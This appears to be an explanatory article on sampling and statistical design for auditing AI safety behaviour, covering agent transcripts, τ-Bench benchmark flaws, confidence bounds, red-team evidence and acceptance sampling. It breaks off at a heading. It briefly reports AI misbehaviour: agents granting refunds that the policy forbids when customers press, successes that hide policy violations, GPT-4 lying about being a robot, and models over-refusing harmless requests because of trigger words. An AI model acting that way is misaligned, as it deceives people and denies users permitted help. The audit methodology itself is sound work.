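# Sampling and statistical design for item-level audits of AI safety behavior

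## What is an item-level audit, and what can it claim?

In an item-level audit of an AI system, a qualified person examines individual pieces of the system's behavior. Each piece, called an *item*, is either a test prompt with the model's response or the full transcript of one run by an agent. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools. A transcript contains the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and the tools' outputs, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The auditor reads the whole item closely and gives a *verdict* of acceptable, failure, or undetermined if the record does not settle the matter.

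A single run can take thousands of steps and an evaluation can produce thousands of runs, so auditors read some items and use them to make claims about the rest. Financial auditors do the same with transactions. The PCAOB, which sets US auditing standards, defines audit sampling in *AS 2315* as examining only part of an account to judge some characteristic of the whole.

### Outcome scores and process checks

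Most evaluations record only an *outcome score* for each item, which is a label such as "refused" or "task passed". A *process check* examines how the outcome came about, using the reasoning text, the actions, the tool calls or a follow-up test.

Suppose a model is asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. It refuses, and the evaluation correctly records this as the right outcome. The model may have refused because the request describes a burglary, or because it has learned to associate refusal with the surrounding words. In the second case, it would also refuse to help an office manager with a good reason to open the cabinet. An auditor can distinguish the two cases by sending the same request without the crime and checking whether the model still refuses.

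Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, with the filing cabinet among their examples. They trained an "uncensored" version of the Llama 3 model on harmful requests paired with refusals, then tested it on harmless rewrites of those requests. The model refused 3.6% of the rewrites before this training and all of them afterwards. When the training mix also included ordinary requests with helpful answers, it refused 71%. A single word can be enough to make a model comply less often with harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment with 256 harmful training queries, about 51 of which contained a chosen word, such as "kill" or "steal". Only the responses to those 51 or so queries included an explicit refusal statement. After training, the model complied less often with harmless queries that contained the word, and about as often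 as before with the others.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that refusals on widely used safety test sets largely disappear when the alarming words are removed but the harmful aim stays. A model can therefore get a high refusal score on such a test set while recognizing little harm. Some test sets include a check for this. *XSTest* (2023) pairs "kill a Python process" with "kill a person", so a model that reacts only to the verb gets one of the two wrong.

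### The τ-Bench Airline case

An outcome score leaves out much more of the process when the system being tested is an agent. In τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra, an agent acts as an airline's customer service representative. It talks to a simulated customer (another language model), looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written policy. The benchmark has 50 tasks, and the usual score, pass^5, is the share of them that an agent can be expected to get right in five out of five attempts.

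In the position paper *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 13 agents on this benchmark. They started with tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. From these they developed a rubric for deciding whether the agent or the benchmark caused a failed run. Two language models applied the rubric, and the researchers then checked every task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Once they excluded these tasks, the average pass^5 across the 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

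An average of 20.8% over all 50 tasks amounts to 10.4 tasks passed, and 40.0% over the remaining 25 amounts to 10, so the 25 faulty tasks had contributed only 0.4 of a task. Half of the benchmark was close to impossible to pass reliably, whatever the agent's ability.

The figure of 25 holds up reasonably well. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Amazon, had independently identified many of the same problems. It flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which are also among the 25, so the two teams agree on 41 of the 50 tasks. Princeton's leaderboard page for the original benchmark now warns of known issues in 24 tasks, and Princeton also runs a version with only the other 26. Careful readers differ over individual tasks, but hardly over the scale of the problem. A more serious limitation is that the rubric was applied only to failed runs, so it could catch tasks that marked good work as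 failure but not tasks that marked bad work as success.

Benchmarks can also record successes that should not count. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 review the recorded successes of three models on τ-Bench's airline and retail tasks. It judged whether the agent had followed the policy, reported data correctly, done what it told the customer it had done, and respected the customer's wishes and questions. Depending on the model and the domain, between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. The researchers read all 131 such airline cases by hand and confirmed about 19 in 20. Some of these violations may again result from errors in the benchmark, since an agent can pass only by breaking the policy when the answer key contradicts it. Even so, the benchmark had separate problems that made agents' scores too low in some cases and too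 high in others, and nobody could have detected either problem from the scores alone.

Kirgis and colleagues also measured how often a customer can talk an agent into breaking the rules, which pass^5 does not capture. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer is instructed to push for something the policy forbids. A language model judged in which runs the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade, which yields a rate for each agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo have roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks are too few to estimate that ratio precisely, but a gap of anywhere near that size would matter to an airline choosing between the two. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report more generally in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that agents with identical accuracy can carry very different risks.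 While reading logs, they also found an agent in the official τ-bench repository whose prompt contained actual benchmark examples.

### Two objections

One objection to all this is that only outcomes matter. On this view, an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen route has still succeeded, evaluators should not prescribe the route, and separate tests can cover safety. Kirgis and colleagues reply that this confuses evaluation with deployment. A benchmark is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and whether its success would carry over to a different environment depends on how it succeeded. The reply seems right for shortcuts and for keyword refusals, which stop working when someone rephrases the request. It is less convincing when the outcome is itself the harm, since checking a database, for example, is enough to learn whether an agent deleted it.

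The other objection is that log analysis has the same problems as the evaluations it examines. Reading transcripts at scale requires language models with complicated rubrics, and these judges must themselves be evaluated. It also costs money that could pay for more test runs. Kirgis and colleagues answer that spotting a specified behavior in a finished transcript is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent may still be a competent judge. They add that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs. They claim only that log analysis provides a valuable signal at reasonable cost, not that it solves the problems of evaluation.

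Their own numbers partly support the worry. The two automated judges flagged 35 and 33 tasks, while the human readers settled on 25. People stopped the regress by checking all 50 tasks, but nobody can check 50,000 transcripts, so at that scale they would have to read a sample.

### The vocabulary of sampling

Suppose an airline has released a customer service agent and stored 50,000 of its conversations, and an auditor has time to read 200. The *target population* is the set of items the auditor wants to make a claim about. That might be these 50,000 conversations, or every conversation the agent will have next year. The *sampling frame* is the list from which the auditor draws, here the stored conversations. If the airline deletes some conversations, or next year's customers ask for different things, the frame may not match the target population.

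The choice of population also changes the statistics. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The uncertainty is larger for the wider set, because the benchmark contains only a selection of those questions.

The *failure rate* is the fixed but unknown share of items in the target population that a perfect close reader would judge to be failures. The share of failures among the 200 conversations estimates this rate, and the estimate's quality depends on how the auditor picked the conversations. In a *random sample*, the auditor uses chance to select items, and every item in the frame has a known probability of selection (in the simplest case, the same one). An auditor who instead opens whatever looks interesting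 gives most items no chance of selection. The AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, likewise requires auditors to give every unit in the population a chance of selection.

Two random samples from the same frame will often contain different numbers of failures, so auditors report a range or a limit together with a confidence level. *95% confidence* means that if many auditors each drew their own random sample and calculated a range by the same rule, about 95 in 100 of those ranges would contain the true failure rate. The confidence level accounts only for chance differences between samples. Wrong verdicts, or a frame that omits the worst conversations, can make the range misleading without making it wider.

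### Four kinds of claim

An auditor of the airline's agent might want to assert any of the following:

1. The agent sometimes grants refunds that the policy forbids.
2. It does so in fewer than 1% of conversations.
3. It does so in about 5% of conversations.
4. It does so less often than a rival agent.

One verified case is enough to show that the behavior exists, whether the auditor found it through a keyword search or a customer's complaint. The auditor's main task is to verify the case, which requires the full instructions and the full transcript. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) gives an example of details being lost when a case is retold. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model hiring a worker on the TaskRabbit website to solve a CAPTCHA and lying to him about being a robot. The story spread widely, but people who repeat it often leave out that a researcher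 had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model.

To claim that the failure rate is below a limit, an auditor needs a random sample large enough that a rate at the limit would very probably have produced more failures than the auditor saw. Finding no failures in 100 conversations does not establish a rate below 1%, because even if exactly one conversation in a hundred is a failure, a random sample of 100 will contain none more than a third of the time. Cen and Alur (2024) make this point in terms of hypothesis testing in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. An auditor who presumes that a system complies, and then finds no violation, has not confirmed compliance. To claim compliance, the auditor has to presume that the system does *not* comply and collect enough evidence to reject that presumption. Cen and Alur point out that this also moves the burden of proof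 and gives the developer a reason to hand over evidence, whereas a developer presumed to comply does best to disclose little.

To claim that the failure rate is about 5%, an auditor needs both a lower and an upper bound, so the audit has to find some failures. Ten failures in a random sample of 200 give an estimate of 5%, with a 95% range of roughly 2.5% to 9%, so "about 5%" somewhat overstates the precision. Both kinds of mistaken verdict matter for this claim, since false alarms raise the estimate and missed failures lower it.

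To compare two agents, an audit needs random samples from the same population (ideally the same tasks), one definition of failure, and a calculation of the uncertainty in the difference. If one agent fails 10 times in 200 conversations and the other fails 16 times in a separate 200, chance alone could easily account for the gap. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark's fixed questions but not over the wider population of similar questions. Changing the definition of failure can also reverse the ranking. In the retail tasks that Cao and colleagues studied, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% on recorded successes. When they counted only successes without a violation, Kimi led by 27% to 16%. That reversal depends on GPT-5's verdicts. Cao and colleagues checked a random 150 of these by hand and confirmed about 89%.

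A set of striking transcripts supports only the claim that the behavior exists. Twelve transcripts of forbidden refunds might be all the failures among 100 conversations, a rate of 12%, or all the failures among a million, a rate of about one in 80,000. Estimating a rate, putting a limit on it or comparing it with another requires the number of items searched and some account of how the search worked. Deliberate searching is still useful for getting to know a set of logs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for that purpose, for example by opening successful runs that were suspiciously short, but says that such exploration is not rigorous evidence until a systematic analysis follows.

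Drug regulators have the same difficulty with case reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in *Drug Adverse Event Overview* that its database of reported side effects cannot be used to estimate how often they occur, because many events go unreported and publicity affects which ones people report. Summerfield and colleagues draw a parallel with the 1970s, when several researchers believed they had taught apes human language. They relied heavily on memorable episodes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and nobody had counted how often apes produced apt combinations by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim.

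## How many items must be read?

Suppose the auditor reads 200 of the airline agent's 50,000 conversations, chosen at random, and finds no failures. The failure rate is probably low, but the auditor cannot conclude from 200 conversations that it is zero. The auditor can calculate how high the rate would have to be to make a sample with no failures implausible.

### The bound from a clean sample

If the failure rate is p, a randomly chosen item is acceptable with probability 1 − p, and n independent items are all acceptable with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the smaller this probability. The *upper bound* at 95% confidence is the rate at which it has shrunk to 5%:

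(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a random sample of 200 conversations contains no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.49%, or about 743 of the 50,000 conversations. At any higher rate, fewer than one such sample in twenty would contain no failures.

Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This shortcut for mental arithmetic is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, provided they had operated on more than 30 patients. The rule gives 1.5% for 200 items and 15% for 20 items, a little above the exact 13.9% for 20. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, found no false alarms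 among 20 test components. It reports the exact figure of 13.9% and compares it with a tolerance of 20% that the researchers had set in advance.

To plan an audit, one solves the same equation for n. The smallest sufficient number of clean items is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. At an assumed 30 minutes per item, the reading takes this long:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean items needed | Hours of reading | 40-hour weeks |
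|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 150 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,498 | 37 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 14,978 | 374 |

One person can rule out a rate of 1% in about a month, but would need more than seven years to rule out 0.01%. The same arithmetic applies to software testing, where *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure.

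The table assumes that the reader notices every failure. If the reader notices only 80% of them, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.8%, and ruling it out takes 373 clean readings instead of 299. Veterinarians routinely make this kind of correction because their tests miss some infected animals (Stevenson 2021, *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*).

### When the sample contains failures

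The exact bound for a sample with failures, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, rests on the same reasoning. For k failures in n items, it is the rate p at which a sample would contain k failures or fewer with probability 5%:

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to i = k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. With k = 0 only the term (1 − p)^n remains, and the result is the clean-sample bound. For other values of k, a statistics package solves the equation. A sample of 300 gives these bounds:

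| Failures in 300 items | Observed rate | Upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.57% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.08% |

After a single failure, the auditor can no longer claim that the rate is below 1%, even though the observed rate is only a third of that. To allow for one failure, the auditor has to read 473 items, and to allow for two, 628. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses a looser standard, a 5% limit at 90% confidence, in tests of a simulated robot's controller. That standard requires 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three. The auditor must choose one of these plans before reading any items, because extending the sample after a failure raises the chance of passing a bad system.

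Missing the target does not show that the true failure rate is above it. One failure in 300 is also compatible with a rate as low as 0.02%. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, European guidance on animal disease, describes the same asymmetry. If every test is negative, prevalence is below the chosen threshold at the stated confidence, but one positive test does not show that prevalence is above that threshold.

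Many AI evaluations use a different error bar, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n). It is unsafe for rare failures because it has zero width when the sample contains no failures, as if the auditor had proved that the rate was exactly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with known success rates and found that nominal 95% intervals of this type contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions.

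For rare events the shortfall can be much larger, and a bigger sample does not reliably reduce it. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that when the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 items but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of all samples of this size. For these samples, the upper end of the interval is roughly 2.96/n, which falls just below 0.5% at n = 592.

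Clopper-Pearson bounds, by contrast, are usually somewhat wider than they need to be. Both Bowyer and colleagues and Brown and colleagues therefore prefer alternatives such as the Wilson interval, whose real coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall below it at particular rates. These alternatives are sensible for estimating a model's accuracy. But to support a claim that a dangerous behavior is rarer than some limit, it seems worth reading a few more items to get Clopper-Pearson's guarantee of at least 95% coverage at every rate.

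### Why an estimate costs more than a bound

Sometimes the airline will want to know the failure rate, for example to budget for wrongly granted refunds. The number of failures in a random sample varies from sample to sample by about its own square root. If the auditor finds k failures, the relative standard error is therefore about 1/√k, and a 95% margin is about twice that. Ten failures give a margin of roughly 60% of the estimate, and it takes about 100 failures to reduce the margin to 20%.

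Finding 100 failures means reading about 2,000 items if the failure rate is 5%, 10,000 if it is 1% and 100,000 if it is 0.1%. Stevenson gives a more exact formula, which for a large population reduces to 1.96² × (1 − p) / (0.2² × p). For a cattle disease with an expected prevalence (p) of 15%, the formula gives a sample of 545 animals. For a failure rate of 1%, it gives 9,508 items, which would take about 4,750 hours to read. That is roughly 32 times as many items as it takes to rule out a 1% rate with a sample that contains no failures.

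Bounds require far fewer readings than estimates, so people are tempted to use them as estimates. European drug labels sort side effects by frequency, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance applies the rule of three to side effects that first appeared after a drug went on sale. This can make an effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common on the label than it is. In an audit, 20 readings with no failures give an upper bound of 13.9%, while 2 failures in 300 readings give an upper bound of 2.1%. The first system may well be the safer one, since its bound is higher because its auditor read fewer items.

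### Fixed sets of items

The formulas so far treat the population as unlimited. Suppose instead that the claim concerns a fixed set of 1,000 transcripts and nothing else. Each clean reading then also takes one acceptable item out of the unread pile, which makes any bad items easier to hit. If D of N items are bad, the probability that a random sample of n misses all of them is

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

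With N = 1,000 and D = 10, this probability is 5.05% for 257 readings and 4.98% for 258. Ruling out ten or more bad transcripts therefore takes 258 clean readings instead of 299, which saves about 20 hours. For the airline's 50,000 conversations, ruling out 500 or more bad ones takes 298 clean readings, which saves only one reading. Accounting for population size saves more readings for estimates, because they need larger samples. Stevenson's full formula, which includes the population size, lowers the number of readings from 9,508 to 7,989.

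The correction matters most when an auditor wants to rule out nearly every failure in a small set. To be 95% confident that at most one of 1,000 transcripts is bad, the auditor has to read 777 and find no bad ones. To be 95% confident that none are bad, the auditor has to read 950 and again find no bad ones.

Leaving the correction out makes the bound slightly too high. *SignalCount* (2026), a system that estimates how many documents in a collection match a description, omits the correction and shows users "fewer than" the bound when its sample contains no match. Using the correction where it does not belong is a more serious mistake. If the 1,000 transcripts are only examples of what the agent does, and the claim is about the agent's behavior in general, the correction does not apply and the auditor needs to read 299 transcripts.

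### Adding prior knowledge

An auditor usually has some idea of the failure rate before reading any items, and a Bayesian analysis represents that belief as a probability distribution called a *prior*. The usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* items. After *k* failures in *n* new items, it becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). The upper bound is then set so that, under this updated distribution, the true failure rate has a 95% probability of falling below it.

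Four auditors with different priors could read the same 300 clean items and reach these bounds:

| Prior | What it expresses | Bound before reading | Bound after 300 clean items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | every rate is equally likely | 95% | 0.99% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | rates near 0 or 1 are more likely | 99.4% | 0.64% |
| Beta(2, 98) | about 2 failures in 100 earlier items | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Beta(1, 999) | about 1 failure in 1,000 earlier items | 0.30% | 0.23% |

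The first two priors are both standard ways to express ignorance, yet their bounds differ by a third. The last prior gives by far the most reassuring bound, but 150 hours of reading lowered it only from 0.30% to 0.23%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much an informative prior can lower the bound. An older contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk below 1.8%. With a prior centered on the old agent's risk, the bound is 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues argue for the informative prior because a supposedly neutral one implies a 50% chance that more than half of all patients will react, which no doctor believes.

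They also show that a cautious bound can mislead when it is used in further calculations. The newborn daughter of one of the three tested positive in a trial screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having a disorder comes out below 2% if the rule-of-three bound is used as the false-alarm rate, but 5.3% if the average of their updated beliefs is used instead. The bound overstated the false-alarm rate, which made the positive result look less serious. An auditor who investigates a flagged transcript could make the same mistake.

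The case for informative priors is strong when the person whose beliefs set the prior also bears the consequences. It is weaker for a safety audit, because a developer may want a favorable prior and an earlier model's record may not apply to a retrained one. Reporting the Clopper-Pearson bound next to any Bayesian bound lets readers see how much of the reassurance came from the sample.

The two kinds of bound also differ in what they guarantee, as Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. A confidence procedure limits how often its user will be wrong, whatever the true rate, while a Bayesian bound describes beliefs and carries no such guarantee. Their example of a Bayesian bound comes from a 2024 evaluation that tested whether two Gemini models could complete a dangerous task with four stages. Each model failed all ten attempts at every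 stage. Starting from uniform priors, the evaluators put the chance of completing one full run below one in 2,700.

That figure applies to a single run, but a deployed agent may try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the same record to calculate how many attempts at individual stages an agent can make while its chance of completing the whole task stays below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The result is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

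### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

An upper bound does not tell a decision maker how strongly a clean result favors a safe model over an unsafe one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this by comparing two hypotheses: the model has an elevated failure rate, p_u, or an acceptable one, p_s. In most of the examples the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

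Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on AdvBench has a ratio of 0.073, which divides the odds by almost 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, which lowers a 50% chance that the model is unsafe to about 44%.

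Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of a test as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a given budget. For reassurance, a clean run of the whole budget sets the ceiling, and no later rescoring or aggregation of the same responses can raise it. This leads to a boundary. If a tester can afford N prompts, wants a ratio of at most τ, and takes the acceptable rate to be r times the elevated one, then a clean result can do the job only when the elevated rate is above roughly

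p_min = ln(1/τ) / (N × (1 − r))

With 100,000 prompts, r = 0.5 and the modest aim of halving the odds, the boundary is about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Below it, even a perfect run is too weak to halve the odds. Using that many prompts assumes automatic scoring. The boundary is about 0.7% for an auditor who can read 200 conversations and about 0.07% for one who can read 2,000.

Kaur tabulates the sample size required for each claim, given here with r = 0.5. *False certification* means that a model with the stated failure rate produces a clean result by luck, with probability (1 − p)^n.

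| Claim from a clean result | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of an unsafe model halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds cut tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds cut a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Recalculating the sixteen numbers from the two formulas gives the same values. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to support every claim in the 1% column but only the weakest claim in the 0.1% column. An unsafe model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would get through AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time.

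Which row a decision maker needs depends on the stakes and on the prior odds that the model is unsafe. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. Release has the lower expected loss once the odds that the model is unsafe fall below 1/L, so the clean result needs a ratio of at most 1/(L × prior odds). With L = 100 and even prior odds, that is 0.01, which takes 915 clean items at the 1% rate. With prior odds of one to nine, 478 are enough.

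### One failure against a clean sheet

A single failure among n items has the likelihood ratio

Λ₁ = (p_u / p_s) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1)

For AdvBench with failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by 1.54 and zero failures divides them by 1.30, so one failure is the stronger evidence. Kaur calculates that the two results are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about ln(1/r) / (2n × (1 − r)), which is 0.133% for 520 prompts. Above that rate, zero failures is the stronger evidence. At 1%, Kaur's main example, it is 1.4 times as strong as one failure on a logarithmic scale.

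In that example, one would expect about five failures in 520 prompts at a 1% failure rate and between two and three at 0.5%. Finding only one therefore favors the safer hypothesis and divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 6.8. Finding none is more reassuring and divides them by 13.7. Kaur notes that a failure switches from counting against the model to counting in its favor at twice the crossing rate, here 0.267%. A failure counts against the model, but by less than finding none would count in its favor, only when the rate is between 0.133% and 0.267%. One reproducible case is still enough to show that the model is able to produce the harmful output, which is a separate claim.

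### How much the assumptions matter

The sample sizes depend heavily on how far apart the two hypotheses are. With an elevated rate of 1%, cutting the odds tenfold takes 230 clean items if the acceptable rate is zero, 255 if it is 0.1%, 458 if it is 0.5%, and 2,281 if it is 0.9%. The boundary for very rare failures is less sensitive to lowering the acceptable rate. Even comparing the unsafe model with a flawless one, the most favorable case, lowers the boundary for 100,000 prompts only from 0.0014% to 0.0007%. Kaur's pessimism about rare harms therefore does not depend on choosing a ratio of one half.

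Test prompts often come in families of variations on one template, so their outcomes may be correlated, which also raises the number of items needed. Suppose each family has ten members whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.1. In a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 430 clean items instead of 299, and cutting the odds tenfold takes 660 instead of 458. The common rule of thumb multiplies sample sizes by 1 + (family size − 1) × correlation, which would raise them to about 570 and 870. Kaur warns that this rule is only approximate, and here it overcorrects.

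A better search can provide more evidence than a larger sample. If a team of testers can draw out harmful behavior from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. About 4,400 prompts with no harmful response would lower the odds by the same factor if unsafe models responded harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and acceptable models to 0.05%. If the team would also have succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, testers need a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and laboratories almost never report such a figure. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt builds on the answers to earlier ones.

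Public documents about leading models often omit even the basic counts. In nine of them, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials. The unit counted also matters. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09% for prompts. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so nobody can calculate how often users would get one.

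### Comparing two models

Showing that one model fails less often than another takes far more reading than bounding the rate of either. The auditor chooses a *power*, the probability that the audit will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. For 80% power and a one-sided test at the 5% level, each model needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 1% and 0.5%, this comes to Kaur's figure of 3,679 items per model. At half an hour per item, reading both samples takes 3,679 hours. An auditor who does not know in advance which model is better needs a two-sided test, which requires about 4,670 items per model. In Kaur's simulations, a test with only the 520 AdvBench prompts detected the halved rate less than a quarter of the time.

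The number of items needed to compare two models again depends on the assumed failure rates. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from 0.2% takes about 1,150 items per model, 1% from 0.8% about 27,600, and 0.1% from 0.05% about 37,000. Comparing common failures takes far fewer items. If two airline agents have true failure rates of 5% and 8%, about 830 conversations from each would usually be enough to tell them apart, but 200 from each would not.

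*Mind the GAP* (2026) gives an idea of how small a difference current agent studies can detect. It compared the behavior of six models under three kinds of instructions, with about 252 runs per model and instruction type. With that many runs, it could reliably detect only differences of at least 10 to 13 percentage points. The runs included three repetitions of each test configuration, which the significance test treated as independent. When the researchers kept one randomly chosen run per configuration, leaving about 84 runs per model and instruction type, 13 of the 16 significant differences remained significant, and the three that did not were the smallest.

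## When can reviewers stop reading?

The sample sizes so far assume that the auditor fixes the number of items in advance. In practice, people look at results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear or the money runs out. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a paper on testing vision-language models, notes that evaluators who pay per query routinely end runs early. Stopping early can save a lot of reading, but an ordinary 95% interval does not account for it.

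### How repeated checking inflates the error rate

Suppose the airline's auditor wants to show that the agent's failure rate is below 1%. The auditor reads 299 conversations and passes the agent if there are no failures. After one failure the auditor reads on to 473, the sample size that allows for one failure, and after a second to 628, which allows for two. Each sample size is valid on its own, but using them in sequence gives the agent three opportunities to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a 4.95% chance of passing at 299, a further 2.60% chance at 473 and a further 1.79% chance at 628, for a total of about 9.3%.

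Checking more often makes false conclusions much more common. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulated 20,000 trials of a reading app that had no effect. The simulated researchers compared two groups after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000, and stopped as soon as an ordinary test showed a difference at the 5% level (when a 95% interval excluded zero). They reached a false conclusion in 37.6% of trials, including 19.5% that did so by 100 pupils per group. A single test at the end was wrong in 5.1% of trials. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found a similar figure, about 35%, for survey researchers who check after every 10 respondents between 100 and 2,500.

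The 5% error rate applies to each check separately. The interval shifts as data come in, and someone who stops at the first favorable result is more likely to stop when the interval has shifted too far from the true rate. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that if a researcher can keep collecting data forever, a false conclusion is typically certain. An auditor who stops after a lucky run will also report an observed failure rate that is too low.

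### Acceptance sampling

Industrial inspectors have long used plans that set in advance when to stop. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* credits Harold Dodge and Romig with popularizing acceptance sampling, which the US military applied to bullets in the Second World War. Testing destroyed the bullets, so the military could not test them all, but shipping them untested risked malfunctions in battle. The inspector tests a random sample from a batch, or *lot*, to decide whether to accept or reject the whole lot, not to estimate its quality.

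A *single plan* consists of a sample size n and an acceptance number c. The inspector accepts the lot if at most c of the n items fail. When a share p of a large lot is defective, the chance of acceptance is the sum in the Clopper-Pearson equation, with c in place of k. The plan's *operating characteristic curve* plots this chance against p and shows how often the plan rejects good lots and accepts bad ones.

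The plan of 299 items with no failures controls only the second of these errors. It rejects a good agent, one with a 0.1% failure rate, 26% of the time. The smallest single-sampling plan that keeps both error rates to 5% has 628 items and allows two failures. Industrial plans can be more lenient. One plan in a US regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, has 500 items and allows up to three defects. It accepts about 99% of lots with 0.1% defects, but also 26% of lots with 1% defects.

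A *double plan* lets the inspector stop early when the first sample is clearly good or clearly bad. In the US Department of Defense table *Double Sampling Plan* (1991), the inspector first examines 34 items from a lot of 401 to 10,000. The inspector accepts the lot if none are defective and rejects it if four or more are. If one, two or three are defective, the inspector examines another 34 and accepts the lot if the two samples together contain at most three defective items. This plan accepts a lot with 10% defective items about 9% of the time. If only 1% of the lot is defective, the inspector can decide after the first sample in 71% of cases and examines 44 items on average. A single-sample plan that allows three defective items needs a sample of 65 for similar protection.

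Unlike the airline auditor's improvised extensions, a double plan has an error rate that covers both stages together. The standards body ISO (2017) prefers double plans when inspection is expensive and waiting for a second sample does no harm, which is often true of stored transcripts.

### Wald's sequential test

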